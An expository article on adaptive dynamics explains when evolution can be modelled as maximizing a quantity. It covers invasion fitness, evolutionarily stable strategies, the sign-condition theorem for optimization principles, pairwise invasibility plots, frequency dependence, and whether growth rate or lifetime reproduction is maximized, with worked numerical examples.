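# When evolution maximizes a quantity, and when it does not

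## Fitness when organisms shape their own environment

In natural selection, heritable differences in survival and reproduction change the make-up of a population over generations. Biologists often model this as optimization. They choose a measure of success, such as the rate at which an animal gathers energy or the number of offspring it has in its lifetime, work out which feasible body or behaviour scores highest, and predict that evolution will produce it. They have used this method to study clutch size, age at maturity, ageing and much else. But the measure of success, which the method treats as fixed, usually changes as the population evolves, because organisms eat the food, fill the nest sites and spread the diseases that determine which of their descendants do well. A trait can therefore be advantageous while it is rare and lose that advantage once every individual has it. Since about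 1990, a group of mathematical biologists has worked out when optimization still gives the right answer, in a branch of theory called adaptive dynamics.

### The fixed landscape and its trouble with arithmetic

Most optimization models are based on the image of a landscape, in which each point is a possible type of organism and its height is that type's fitness. A population under selection moves uphill. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the image in 1932. According to *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* (Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004), Wright meant a plot of a population's mean fitness against its gene frequencies. Later authors instead plotted an individual's fitness against its traits, and Wright accepted that the metaphor fails when a type's success depends on how common it is. Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930, by which selection raises a population's mean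 fitness, likewise holds only when fitness values stay constant.

A constant nonzero growth rate cannot last. At 1% a year, a thousand individuals would become about 21 million after a thousand years and a 47-digit number after ten thousand. At minus 1% a year, they would fall to a single individual in about 700 years. In *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) make the general point that if fitness did not respond to the types currently present, every population would grow to infinity or die out, unless its fitness was exactly zero. Real populations persist within bounds for long periods, so the growth rate of any type that has become common must have fallen along the way.

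Fisher supposed that a steady "deterioration" of the environment cancels the progress that selection makes. He attributed this deterioration to mutation and to undirected changes in climate, geology and the surrounding living world. Dieckmann and Ferrière attribute it to the evolving population itself. A type with an advantage over its rivals loses that advantage once most of its rivals are copies of itself.

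### Traits, environments and the loop between them

A *trait*, written X, is any heritable property or set of properties that selection can change, such as a birth rate, an age at maturity, or a preference for one food over another. A trait is also called a *strategy*, though the word doesn't imply that the organism plans. The *environment*, written E, is everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of its own species.

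In *A Beginner's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, Diekmann (2004) offers a practical test for what belongs in E. One lists environmental conditions until, with all of them given, individuals no longer influence one another. The list might include light intensity for plants, food concentration or predation pressure for animals, and the rate of infection for hosts of a disease. Organisms then interact only through these conditions, as when a tree casts shade that slows its neighbour's growth.

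The *resident* is the established type, which determines the environment. A *mutant* is a new type that is still too rare to affect the environment. In the environmental feedback loop, the environment set by the resident determines which mutants can spread, and a mutant that takes over becomes the next resident and changes the environment again.

To keep both halves of the loop in view, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, write fitness as ρ(X,E), the long-run average growth rate per head of type X in environment E. The definition rests on a thought experiment. Place a clone of type X in an environment that may fluctuate but has no lasting trend, do not let the clone's own growth alter that environment, and follow its numbers N over a long time T:

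ρ(X,E) = the limit of [ln N(T) − ln N(0)] / T as T grows.

The logarithms matter when conditions vary. For example, if good and bad years alternate, and a type doubles in good years and shrinks to 40% of its numbers in bad ones, its numbers change by a factor of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 every two years. Its ρ is therefore about −0.11 and it dies out, even though its average yearly multiplier is 1.2.

Now write E(X) for the environment that type X creates when it is the resident. Then

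ρ(X, E(X)) = 0

for every X that can persist at all. If the value were positive, the resident population would grow without limit; if it were negative, the population would vanish and X would not be a resident. The argument does not need a steady population, and it covers residents whose numbers cycle or fluctuate chaotically. It also covers good and bad designs alike, so a resident's fitness in its own environment reveals nothing about how well built the resident is. Only the growth of a different type in that same environment does.

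*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (Brännström, Johansson and von Festenberg, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Each individual gives birth at rate b and dies at rate dn, where n is the number of individuals present. Growth per head is b − dn, so the population settles at n = b/d, where growth is zero. With b = 2 and d = 0.01 (numbers chosen here for illustration), that is 200 individuals. A mutant with birth rate 2.1 would grow at rate 2.1 in an empty habitat, but among 200 residents it grows at 2.1 − 2 = 0.1. It spreads and replaces the old type, and the population rises to 210. At that size, the mutant's growth rate is zero and the old type's would be −0.1.

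### Two measures of growth, r and R0

In a constant environment, ρ is the exponential growth rate r. Another common measure is R0, the expected number of offspring an individual leaves in its lifetime (for a disease, the expected number of new infections one infection causes). Both depend on the environment as well as the type.

Both come from the same life table. Let l(a) be the probability of surviving to age a and m(a) the average number of offspring at that age. R0 is the sum of l(a)m(a) over all ages. The growth rate r is the number that satisfies

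1 = the sum over all ages a of e^(−ra) l(a) m(a).

The factor e^(−ra) discounts late births. In a growing population an early offspring counts for more, because it starts its own family sooner.

Baldini (2015), in *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution*, uses two imaginary types to show that types with the same R0 can grow at very different rates. Every individual lives two seasons and leaves two offspring, so R0 is 2 for both types. Type A has one offspring in each season, while type B has both in its second. Starting from one newborn of each, there are 144 of type A and 32 of type B after ten seasons, and about 2.2 million and 33,000 after thirty. Solving the equation above gives r ≈ 0.48 for A and r ≈ 0.35 for B. A higher R0 can even go with a lower r. A type that leaves three offspring, all at age four, has the highest R0 of the three types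 but the lowest growth rate, r ≈ 0.27.

The growth rate r is positive exactly when R0 is above 1, and negative exactly when R0 is below 1. If we replace r in the equation with a variable z, the sum equals R0 at z = 0, where nothing is discounted, and falls as z rises because every term shrinks. The growth rate r is the value of z at which the sum equals 1. If R0 is above 1, z has to rise above zero to bring the sum down to 1, so r is positive. If R0 is below 1, z has to fall below zero to bring the sum up to 1, so r is negative. Gyllenberg and colleagues prove the same result for organisms born in several different states, such as different sizes or places. In a constant environment, then, either measure is enough to tell whether a type will increase or decline, and one can use whichever is easier to compute.

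### How R0 can be maximized and still equal 1

Life-history texts often state that evolution maximizes R0 and then add, seemingly in contradiction, that R0 must equal 1 because the population is not growing. Metz and colleagues attribute the confusion to notation that leaves out the environment. Writing R0(X,E) instead resolves the confusion.

Suppose type X would leave 5 surviving offspring in an uncrowded habitat and type Y would leave 6, and crowding kills the same fraction of both types' young.

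| | Uncrowded habitat | Environment set by X | Environment set by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 of type X | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| R0 of type Y | 6 | 1.2 | 1 |

When X is the resident, its numbers rise until only one in five of its young survives, which brings its R0 to 1. Type Y then has an R0 of 1.2 and spreads. Once Y has taken over, crowding is heavier and only one in six survives, so Y's R0 falls to 1, which is still the highest of any type in the environment Y has made. Each resident type has an R0 of 1 in its own environment, so "maximized" refers to a comparison of different types in one environment.

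Baldini makes a related criticism of models of human evolution. When crowding affects births or deaths, a type's R0 depends on population size, and the fact that a population has stopped growing does not justify choosing the R0 at one size and maximizing it. In the table, Y ranks above X in all three columns, so the choice of column does not change the result. With other kinds of crowding, the order of the types can change from column to column.

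### Invasion fitness

The long-run growth rate of a rare mutant Y in the environment set by residents of type X, written ρ(Y, E(X)), determines whether the mutant can spread. This rate is the mutant's *invasion fitness*. Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992), in *How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?*, gave the idea its general form. They extended the selection coefficient of textbook genetics, which compares the survival of two types, to populations where individuals differ in age, size or location and conditions vary from year to year.

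The extension works because a rare mutant does not alter its own surroundings, so its numbers follow linear equations. Each year, the numbers in each age or size class are multiplied by a matrix of survival and birth rates, which the residents and the weather determine. A theorem on products of such matrices guarantees, under broad conditions, a single long-run growth rate that does not depend on the mutants' initial mix of ages and sizes. When both types are common, the equations are nonlinear and often intractable.

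Dieckmann and Ferrière give an example in which the resident population may never reach a stable size. Each year a population of size N multiplies by a factor λ·e^(−αN), where the trait determines λ and α measures the effect of crowding. For large λ, the population size fluctuates, sometimes chaotically. The resident's long-run growth rate is still zero, so ln λ equals α times its average population size. A mutant with factor λ′ experiences the same crowding, so its invasion fitness is ln λ′ − ln λ. Any mutant with a higher λ can invade, even when the population fluctuates chaotically. Evolution therefore maximizes λ, but as λ rises, the fluctuations grow and the lowest population sizes approach zero, which raises the risk of extinction.

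Invasion fitness replaced a fixed fitness value because a fixed value would have to rank all types for all circumstances, and in most ecological settings no such ranking exists. The 1992 article concluded that there is "no general sense" in which evolution maximizes fitness. Invasion fitness only has to be defined for the environments that residents actually create, and its sign shows which mutants can enter at each stage. The word "fitness" still has its other meaning in population genetics, where, as *Fitness* (Metz 2008) explains, it is used to track short-term changes in the frequencies of types under much simplified ecology.

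Invasion fitness relies on three conditions. The population must be large and well mixed, so that many others affect each individual and no single one matters much. If organisms interact with the same few neighbours all their lives, a mutant's neighbours encounter it often, even when it is rare in the population as a whole. Favourable mutations must be rare enough for the population to settle before the next one arises. Offspring must inherit the parent's type unchanged, as in clones, though many of the results carry over to sexual species. Even under these conditions, a mutant with positive invasion fitness has only a chance of spreading, because a lone carrier may die by accident before it breeds, whereas a mutant with negative invasion fitness is certain to disappear.

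### Finding an evolutionarily stable strategy

An *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, is a trait value that no mutant can invade once it is established. John Maynard Smith and George Price coined the term in 1973, and in 1996 Metz and colleagues described how to find an ESS when the environment responds to the residents. Brännström and colleagues add extra mortality of 0.1e^b to the earlier birth-rate model, which keeps the birth rate b from rising forever. With d = 0.01 as before, fitness is b − 0.1e^b − 0.01n.

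1. Find the best trait for each environment. At any density n, fitness is highest where a further increase in b costs exactly as much as it yields. That happens when 0.1e^b = 1, so b = ln 10, or about 2.30.
2. Find the environment each trait creates. Residents multiply until their fitness is zero, which gives about 73 individuals for b = 1, 126 for b = 2, 130 for b = 2.30 and 99 for b = 3.
3. Look for a trait that is best in the environment it creates. A birth rate of 2.30 produces 130 individuals, and among 130 individuals 2.30 is the best birth rate. Residents with b = 3 fail this test, since among their 99 individuals a mutant with b = 2.30 grows at a rate of 0.31.
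4. Check that evolution can get there. Below 2.30 slightly higher birth rates can invade, and above it slightly lower ones can, so small mutations lead to 2.30 from either side.

This calculation was easy because crowding lowers every type's fitness by the same amount, so the best birth rate is the same at every density. The best ratio of sons to daughters, however, depends on the population. Diekmann uses Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio as an informal example. Every child has one father and one mother, so if only 30% of the young are sons, the average son will have 70/30, or 2.3, times as many children as the average daughter, and a mother gains most grandchildren by bearing only sons. If 70% are sons, she gains most by bearing only daughters. The best trait jumps from one extreme to the other as the population changes, and only when half the young are sons can no mother gain by changing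 her own ratio. A mostly female population could produce more young, but mothers who bear more sons could easily invade it.

An ESS resists invasion, but evolution does not necessarily reach it. Diekmann illustrates this with driving on the left in Britain and on the right in France. Each rule is unbeatable where most drivers follow it, and which one a country ends up with depends on where its majority started. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a further difficulty in some models, where no mutant can invade a certain trait value, yet gradual evolution leads away from it whenever the population starts nearby. A population would hold such a value only if it had begun there.

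Metz and colleagues warned in 1996 that, for realistic organisms, the four steps together tend to require more computing power than is available. Maximizing one function of the traits would be far simpler, but it is safe only if the environment acts on fitness, in effect, through a single number and always in the same direction. An ESS maximizes fitness in the environment that it creates, and nobody knows that environment before finding the ESS.

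## The condition for an optimization principle

A shortcut to the ESS therefore has to score types without referring to the environment. Metz and colleagues call such a score an *optimization principle*. It is a function ψ(X) of the traits X alone whose maximum gives the outcome of evolution under every possible constraint on the traits. A constraint limits which types can exist. For example, physiology may rule out a bird that lays many large eggs.

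Metz and colleagues define a counterpart for the environment, a *pessimization principle*, which is a function φ(E) of the environment alone that evolution minimizes under every constraint. One can think of φ as the quality of the environment for the organisms. Where such a function exists, evolution lowers this quality until only the types that can just cope remain. They also call it a *Verelendung* principle, after the German word for impoverishment.

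### Why the principle must hold under every constraint

An optimization principle requires more than a function that has its maximum at the ESS. Gyllenberg and colleagues argue that such a function always exists and is uninformative, because one can find the ESS by other means and then write down any function that peaks there.

In the earlier birth-rate model, with fitness b − 0.1e^b − 0.01n, the ESS is b = 2.30. The function −(b − 2.30)² also peaks there, but it can fail when only some birth rates are feasible. If the only feasible rates are 1.5 and 3, the function is larger at b = 3, which is closer to 2.30. But evolution ends at b = 1.5, because a mutant with b = 1.5 grows at a rate of 0.06 among residents with b = 3, while a mutant with b = 3 declines at the same rate among residents with b = 1.5. The function b − 0.1e^b gives the right answer, with a value of 1.05 at b = 1.5 and 0.99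 at b = 3. It also does so for any other set of feasible birth rates, so it is a true optimization principle.

The strict definition also fits how biologists work. They usually derive a quantity from the population dynamics and then ask how the best type changes with the constraints. This makes sense only if evolution maximizes the same quantity under every set of constraints.

### The theorem

Metz and colleagues circulated their theorem in 1996 and published it in a journal in 2008. A model has an optimization principle if and only if there are functions ψ and φ such that

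sign ρ(X,E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)]

for every type X and every environment E that some resident can create. The left side is positive, zero or negative according to whether type X grows, holds steady or declines in environment E. On the right, ψ(X) measures the type's ability to cope and φ(E) the quality of the environment. A type grows where its ability more than makes up for poor conditions. The sum does not have to equal the growth rate, but it must have the same sign.

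The same condition can be stated in two other ways. One is that the traits act through a single number ψ, and in any given environment a higher ψ can only help a type to grow. Equivalently, the environment acts through a single number φ, and a higher φ can only help any given type to grow. The form for traits is close to a common justification for optimization models, that a more efficient organism has higher fitness in any relevant environment. Metz and colleagues remark that biologists rarely state the qualifier "in any relevant environment".

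### The proof

Start by assuming the sign condition. A resident neither grows nor declines in its own environment E(X), so ψ(X) + φ(E(X)) = 0, or

ψ(X) = −φ(E(X)).

A type that copes better creates a worse environment. When a mutant Y appears in a population of resident X, its growth rate has the sign of ψ(Y) + φ(E(X)), which equals ψ(Y) − ψ(X). The mutant can therefore invade exactly when its ψ is higher than the resident's. In any set of feasible types, the one with the highest ψ can resist invasion by all the others, and each replacement raises ψ and lowers φ. So ψ is an optimization principle and φ is a pessimization principle.

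For the converse, assume only that maximizing some function ψ gives the right outcome under every constraint. We need a φ that satisfies the sign condition. For each type X, define the quality of the environment it creates as φ(E(X)) = −ψ(X). Then choose a constraint that leaves just two feasible types, X and Y.

If ψ(Y) is higher than ψ(X), maximizing ψ picks Y. This is correct only if Y can invade a population of X and X cannot invade a population of Y. If the two values are equal, neither type may have an advantage, so each must have zero growth in the other's environment. The growth rate of Y among residents of type X therefore has the sign of ψ(Y) − ψ(X), which equals ψ(Y) + φ(E(X)) because φ(E(X)) is defined as −ψ(X). Since X and Y can be any two types, and some resident creates each relevant environment, the sign condition holds for every type in every relevant environment. φ has only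 one value for each environment, because two types that create the same environment both have zero growth there and so have equal ψ values.

The sign condition follows if either the environment or the traits act through one number. Suppose the environment acts through φ(E), and a higher φ always helps. Type X breaks even in the environment it creates, where φ equals φ(E(X)). It grows at any higher φ and declines at any lower one, so its growth rate has the sign of φ(E) − φ(E(X)). Setting ψ(X) = −φ(E(X)) gives the sign condition. If instead the traits act through one number, ψ(X), each environment has a break-even value of ψ, above which types grow and below which they decline. Setting φ(E) to minus that value gives the sign condition again.

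The proof also gives a method of calculation. Once we know which single environmental number matters, we can find the value at which each type neither grows nor shrinks in number, and choose the type that can hold steady under the worst conditions. This replaces the search for a type that is best in the environment it creates. The resulting ψ is unique except for its scale, because any increasing function of it ranks the types in the same order.

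### Birds competing for nest sites

Metz and colleagues illustrate the theorem with birds that compete for s nest sites. A bird breeds only if it obtains a site in spring, and a breeding bird of type X then raises ψ(X) young, where ψ reflects its ability to gather energy. Breeders and young survive the winter with probability p. Next spring the survivors draw lots for the sites, and the losers drop out of the population. If n birds survive the winter, each obtains a site with probability s/n, so the numbers of type X change every year by a factor of

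p(1 + ψ(X))s/n.

The population is steady when this factor is 1, that is, when n = ps(1 + ψ).

For example, let p = 0.5, s = 100 and ψ = 3. The population then has 200 winter survivors, half of which obtain a site. A mutant that raises four young grows by a factor of 0.5 × 5 × 0.5 = 1.25 a year. As it takes over, the number of winter survivors rises to 250 and the chance of obtaining a site falls to 40%. The old type's numbers are now multiplied by 0.8 each year, so it cannot return.

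This takes the form of the theorem if φ = 1 − n/(ps). With 200 birds, φ is −3, so ψ + φ is 0 for the resident and 1 for the mutant. The mutant's growth rate is ln 1.25, or about 0.22, which differs from 1 but has the same sign. Evolution maximizes the number of young per breeding bird and minimizes each bird's chance of a nest site. The number of breeding birds stays at 100.

The environmental variable in this example is the number of birds competing for nest sites, which changes as the birds evolve. The number of sites is easy to mistake for this variable because the shortage of sites limits the population, but the number of sites never changes.

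### When the faster-growing type loses

In the nest-site model, the winning type grows faster than the losing type in every environment. The theorem does not require this. Metz and colleagues give a model in which a type's numbers change each year by a factor of a·f^b, where f falls from 1 in an empty habitat towards 0 as crowding increases. The trait a is the type's growth factor without crowding and b is its sensitivity to crowding. Its long-run growth rate is

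ρ = ln a + bφ,

where φ is the long-run average of ln f. The type breaks even at φ = −(ln a)/b, so evolution maximizes (ln a)/b. This remains true when the population fluctuates chaotically, because φ is an average over time. How much each individual adds to the crowding makes no difference to the outcome.

The table compares the yearly growth factors of a hardy type (a = 4, b = 1) and a fast type (a = 9, b = 2). The values of a and b are chosen here for illustration.

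| | Empty habitat (f = 1) | Environment set by the fast type (f = 1/3) | Environment set by the hardy type (f = 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy type | 4 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Fast type | 9 | 1 | 0.56 |

In an empty habitat, the fast type's growth factor is more than twice the hardy type's, yet the hardy type can invade the fast type and not the reverse. The quantity (ln a)/b ranks them correctly, at 1.39 for the hardy type and 1.10 for the fast type. A biologist who predicted the winner from growth in uncrowded conditions would be wrong, even though this model has an optimization principle. Here, too, the sum of ψ and φ matches only the sign of the growth rate. Metz and colleagues point out that no choice of ψ and φ makes their sum equal to the growth rate itself.

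### Effective dimension

Whether an optimization principle exists depends on the *effective dimension* of the feedback, which is the number of environmental variables that independently affect whether a mutant's growth rate is positive or negative. A long list of environmental variables therefore does not by itself rule out an optimization principle.

Metz and colleagues change the nest-site model so that birds without a site stay alive and winter survival varies from year to year. The environment now consists of two fluctuating quantities, winter survival p and the number of birds n. A type's growth rate is the average of ln p plus the average of ln(1 + ψs/n). A higher ψ raises this sum for any sequence of good and bad years, so ψ is still an optimization principle. The theorem implies that a matching φ exists, which condenses both quantities into one number, although nobody can write down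 a formula for it.

Two variables can also combine more simply, as a product. Gyllenberg and colleagues describe a plant with seedling, juvenile and flowering stages, using a method developed by Claus Rueffler and co-workers. The plant's autumn seeds must survive the winter and then the seedling stage, while its spring seeds become juveniles within the same year. Crowding lowers survival both over the winter and in the seedling stage. Since every autumn seed is exposed to both effects and spring seeds to neither, only the product of the two effects matters. Evolution favours the plant that can persist at the lowest value of this product.

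Suppose that a juvenile has a 20% chance of remaining a juvenile the next year and a 50% chance of flowering, that half of the flowering plants survive each year, and that 40% of uncrowded seedlings become juveniles. A plant with 10 autumn seeds and 0.2 spring seeds a year breaks even when crowding reduces the yield from autumn seeds to 15% of its uncrowded value. A plant with 6 autumn seeds and 0.6 spring seeds breaks even at about 8%, so it tolerates more crowding and outcompetes the first, even though it produces fewer seeds in total.

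If crowding also lowered the survival of spring seeds, independently of its effect on autumn seeds, the effective dimension would be two. The plant with more autumn seeds would do better than the other where spring seeds survive poorly, and worse where autumn seeds do, so no single ranking would hold in both environments. If each plant mainly crowded the kind of seed it relies on, each could invade the other.

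### A single number is not enough

A single environmental number guarantees an optimization principle only if it affects all types in the same direction. Metz and Geritz (2016) stress this condition in *Frequency dependence 3.0* because a number that helps some types and harms others can produce cycles.

Suppose three types of alga differ in how acidic they make a pond, and acidity is the only thing that affects their growth. Type A brings the acidity to level 1, type B to level 2 and type C to level 3. The table shows whether each type grows (+), declines (−) or holds steady (0).

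| | Level 1, set by A | Level 2, set by B | Level 3, set by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | − | + |
| Type B | + | 0 | − |
| Type C | − | + | 0 |

Type B replaces A, C replaces B, and A replaces C. No function of the traits could rise at every step, because its value for A would have to be higher at the end of the cycle than at the start.

The cycle arises because A declines when acidity goes from level 1 to level 2 but grows at level 3. If higher acidity always helped, A would break even at level 1 and grow at levels 2 and 3. It could then invade both of the other types, and neither could invade A. Evolution would end with A and the lowest acidity. Cyclic dominance also occurs in real organisms, including some lizards and bacteria.

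### Conditions on who can invade whom

It can be hard to tell which features of the environment matter, or how to combine them. Gyllenberg and Service (2012), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of an optimisation principle*, avoided the question by looking only at which types can invade which residents. An optimization principle assigns each type a number, and a type can invade exactly the residents with lower numbers. Such a principle can therefore exist only if the types can be ranked by which can invade which.

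Two types that can invade each other cannot be ranked, since each would have to stand above the other. The sex ratio is an example. Among residents whose young are 30% sons, a mother who bears 70% sons has about 1.38 times as many grandchildren as a resident mother. Among residents whose young are 70% sons, a mother who bears 30% sons has the same advantage. No function of the sex ratio alone can increase with both changes. Two types that exclude each other, like driving on the left and driving on the right, cannot be ranked either. A single cycle of the rock-scissors-paper kind is also enough to show that a model has no optimization principle.

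A tie can make a ranking impossible even without a cycle of three distinct types. Suppose that Y declines among residents of type X, but X neither grows nor declines among residents of type Y. Neither can invade the other, yet a ranking would have to place X both above Y and level with it. Gyllenberg and colleagues therefore also rule out mutual exclusion in which one of the growth rates is zero, and cycles in which up to two of the three steps are neutral.

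With a finite number of types, these conditions are enough, because one can number the types from lowest to highest. When traits vary continuously, a ranking may exist without any function that represents it. For example, types could be ranked as a dictionary ranks words, by one trait first and by a second only to break ties. Each value of the first trait would then need its own interval of numbers to hold all the values of the second, and the number line does not have room for that many separate intervals.

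Gyllenberg and Service rule this out by requiring invasion fitness to change continuously, without jumps, as either the resident or the mutant changes. The dictionary ranking violates this requirement because the tiniest difference in the leading trait overrides any difference in the other. Gyllenberg and Service also require that some list of types, which may be infinite, comes arbitrarily close to every possible type, as fractions do to every point on a line. Ordinary measurements such as size or age satisfy this second requirement.

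Their result shows that a suitable function exists but seldom helps biologists find it. Metz and Geritz note that the general construction takes infinitely many operations. For practical calculations, biologists still need to find a formula for ψ by studying the organism and its environment.

### Reading a pairwise invasibility plot

When the trait is a single number, a *pairwise invasibility plot* shows all possible invasions in one diagram. The resident's trait value is on the horizontal axis and the mutant's is on the vertical axis. Shading marks the points where the mutant can invade. Along the diagonal, where mutant and resident are the same, the mutant's growth rate is zero.

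In the birth-rate model, mutants with b between about 1.4 and 3 can invade residents with b = 3, so the vertical line above 3 is shaded between those two values. A mutant with b of about 1.4 is neutral, meaning that it neither grows nor declines. All such neutral pairs form a second line, which crosses the diagonal at the ESS, b = 2.30.

Reflecting the plot across the diagonal swaps the roles of resident and mutant. For an optimization principle to exist, every shaded area must land on a blank area, and every blank area on a shaded one. If shading lands on shading, the two types can invade each other, and if blank lands on blank, they exclude each other. In the journal version of their article, Metz and colleagues describe plots that meet this condition as easy to recognize. When the two axes have the same scale, the second neutral line in such a plot crosses the diagonal at a right angle,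 so a slanted crossing rules out an optimization principle.

The reflection test cannot detect cycles, which involve three types. Gyllenberg and colleagues give a further test for plots in which the trait varies continuously. For every resident and mutant that are neutral to each other, the vertical lines above their two values on the horizontal axis must be shaded in exactly the same places. In the birth-rate model, the lines above 1.4 and 3 are both shaded from 1.4 to 3, so this pair passes. If every neutral pair passes and the plot also passes the reflection test, the model has an optimization principle.

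Another way to find a failure is to look for a rectangle, with sides parallel to the axes, that has two diagonally opposite corners shaded and the other two blank. Its corners pair two residents with two mutants, and each mutant can invade only the resident that the other mutant cannot. This is impossible in a ranking, because any mutant that can invade the stronger resident can also invade the weaker one.

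These plots work only for a single trait. The same invasion conditions apply with several traits, but a two-dimensional plot cannot show them all.

### Why such models are exceptional but common in textbooks

Gyllenberg and colleagues call models with an optimization principle "highly nongeneric", meaning that most small changes to the equations destroy the property. Invasion fitness depends on two types, the resident and the mutant. For an optimization principle to exist, the sign of invasion fitness must depend only on the difference between one function's values for the mutant and the resident. If a second environmental variable affects types even slightly differently, the invasibility plot usually loses its exact symmetry.

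Counting the possible tables gives some idea of how restrictive the conditions are. With three types and no ties, each of the three pairs has four possible outcomes: only the first type can invade the second, only the second can invade the first, both can invade, or neither can. This makes 64 possible tables, of which only 6 are rankings. With five types, there are about a million tables and 120 rankings. The share of tables that are rankings falls steeply as the number of types grows, but this share is not the probability of finding a ranking in nature, because ecological outcomes are not random draws from the possible tables.

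Textbooks give a different impression because they use simple models. For example, assuming that crowding adds the same death rate to every type guarantees that an optimization principle exists. Metz and colleagues blame the large number of optimization principles in the literature on "our own, unwitting or deliberate, moulding of evolutionary scenarios". Evolution maximizes r or R0 measured in one fixed environment only under still more special assumptions.

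The argument implies that a modeller who maximizes a function of the traits is making a claim about how organisms affect one another through their environment, and needs to defend that claim. It does not show that every optimization model gives a wrong answer. Because the argument is about models, it also does not measure how often natural populations come close to meeting the conditions.

### Defining frequency dependence

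The theorem also helped settle what biologists mean by frequency-dependent selection. In population genetics, which traditionally ignores changes in population size, the term is fairly clear. If the numbers of two types change by factors V1 and V2 each generation, selection is frequency-dependent when the ratio V1/V2 changes with the types' shares of the population, and frequency-independent when the ratio is constant.

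In *The Enigma of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, Heino, Metz and Kaitala (1997) showed that this clarity disappears once crowding limits the population. A successful mutant's growth rate falls to zero as it takes over, so the usual definitions, taken literally, make all long-term selection frequency-dependent. Many ecologists use the term more narrowly, for selection that favours rare types and so allows different types to coexist.

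Heino and colleagues proposed classifying selection by the number of variables needed to describe the environmental feedback. Selection is frequency-independent in the classical sense if the feedback kills all types indiscriminately. They called frequency dependence trivial if the feedback acts through one variable in some other way, and weak if it acts through more than one. They reserved "strong" for cases in which feedback through several variables gives rare types an advantage.

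Metz and Geritz later replaced this scheme with a definition that uses only the signs of invasion fitness. They call a model frequency-independent if its types form a ranking, which is equivalent to having an optimization principle. One reason for the change was that the number of variables can depend on the measure of fitness. A feedback that acts on the growth rate through one variable may need several to describe its effect on R0. Whether a type grows or declines is the same under both measures, so a definition based on signs does not depend on which one is used. The other reason was that feedback through one variable can still produce cycles, which most ecologists regard as a clear case of frequency dependence.

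The nest-site model is frequency-independent under either scheme, because the mutant's yearly factor is always 1.25 times the resident's. The hardy and fast types fall in the trivial class under Heino and colleagues' older scheme, because they respond differently to crowding. Under Metz and Geritz's newer definition they are frequency-independent, because the hardy type always wins. The algae in the pond are also in the trivial class under the older scheme, but their cycle makes them frequency-dependent under the newer one.

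Since few realistic models meet the strict definition, Metz and Geritz redefined "weak frequency dependence" to mean that a model's invasion fitness, including its slopes and curvatures, is very close to that of a model with an optimization principle. They proved that evolution by small steps still ends near a peak of the approximate ψ if the difference in invasion fitness is small enough and the approximate ψ is smooth with well-separated peaks. Some pairs of types can coexist for a while, but further mutations eventually replace them with a single type. They left open how to find the approximate ψ for a given model.

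## Age at maturity: growth rate or lifetime reproduction

The two best-known optimization principles in the study of life histories are maximizing the growth rate r and maximizing the lifetime number of offspring R0. Biologists have long disagreed about which one evolution maximizes, and Metz and colleagues cited three of the same textbooks for both views. The choice affects predictions of when an animal should begin to breed. An animal that waits can grow larger and then have more young each year, but it may die before it breeds. In a growing population, r gives less weight to late births, so maximizing r usually leads to a prediction of earlier maturity than maximizing R0.

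A common argument for R0 is that most populations are not growing. Baldini quotes the biologist Eric Charnov, who in 1991 called R0 "a Darwinian fitness measure appropriate for a nongrowing population". Baldini accepts this only for short-term changes in gene frequencies.

Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, showed that evolution may maximize the growth rate r, lifetime reproduction R0 or one of many other quantities, depending on where in the life cycle crowding acts. This is true even though the populations they considered, each made up of one type, stay at a steady size.

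### Two ways for crowding to act

Suppose that crowding adds the same death rate, μ, to individuals of every type and age. The chance of surviving to age a then falls by a factor of e^(−μa), and the equation for r becomes

1 = the sum over all ages a of e^(−(r + μ)a) l(a) m(a),

where l and m are survival and births in an uncrowded habitat. Since r + μ now stands where r stood before, it must equal the uncrowded growth rate. Crowding therefore lowers r by μ for every type. The type with the highest uncrowded r can withstand the most crowding, and evolution maximizes r.

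Now suppose that crowding acts on one stage of life and the trait on another. For example, crowding may kill some newly hatched chicks, while the trait affects only the survivors. If a fraction φ of the chicks survives the crowding, then

R0(X,E) = φ(E) × R0(X, uncrowded).

Every type loses the same share of its lifetime offspring, so evolution maximizes the uncrowded R0. Early births have no special advantage because the resident population is not growing.

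Baldini lists three kinds of crowding that justify using R0. Crowding may multiply births at every age by the same factor, multiply the chance of reaching breeding age by some factor, or do both, as long as each factor is the same for all types. Crowding that adds to the death rate throughout life does not justify using R0, because types that breed late are exposed to the added risk for longer.

In both standard cases, crowding changes the values of r or R0 but keeps the types in the same order. Metz and colleagues say that evolution "just maximizes" r if r is an optimization principle whichever environment one measures it in. This holds if and only if

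r(X,E) = α(r(X,E0), E),

where E0 is any fixed environment and α increases with its first argument. The condition for R0 is the same, with ln R0 in place of r. If one type has a higher r than another in one environment, it must have a higher r in all the others that residents can create. A biologist could then measure r in whichever of them is most convenient. Under a weaker condition, r works only when one measures it in a particular environment. In that environment, a higher r must never turn growth into decline elsewhere, but the order of r values may otherwise change.

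### Six kinds of crowding

Metz and colleagues applied these results to a very simple animal. Juveniles die at rate μJ and mature at age T. Adults die at rate μA and produce young at rate T − 1, so later maturity brings a higher birth rate. Only T evolves. A juvenile reaches maturity with probability e^(−μJ·T), and adult life lasts 1/μA on average, which gives

R0 = (T − 1) e^(−μJ·T) / μA.

The growth rate r is the solution of

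(T − 1) e^(−(r + μJ)T) = r + μA.

Crowding could limit this population in six ways:

- It could raise all death rates equally. This is the standard case for r.
- It could raise only the adult death rate, reduce the birth rate by some factor, or add a fixed delay before maturity. Each of these reduces R0 by the same factor for every T, so evolution maximizes R0.
- It could slow development, so that the juvenile period becomes, say, twice as long for every type, or it could raise only the juvenile death rate. Late-maturing types then suffer more than early ones, and neither r nor R0 gives the right answer.

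For the last two kinds of crowding, we can still find the worst conditions that each type can tolerate. Setting R0 to 1 and solving for the juvenile death rate gives

ψ(T) = [ln(T − 1) − ln μA] / T.

This is the highest juvenile death rate at which a type can maintain its numbers. The same formula applies to slower development because doubling the juvenile period reduces survival to maturity by the same amount as doubling the juvenile death rate.

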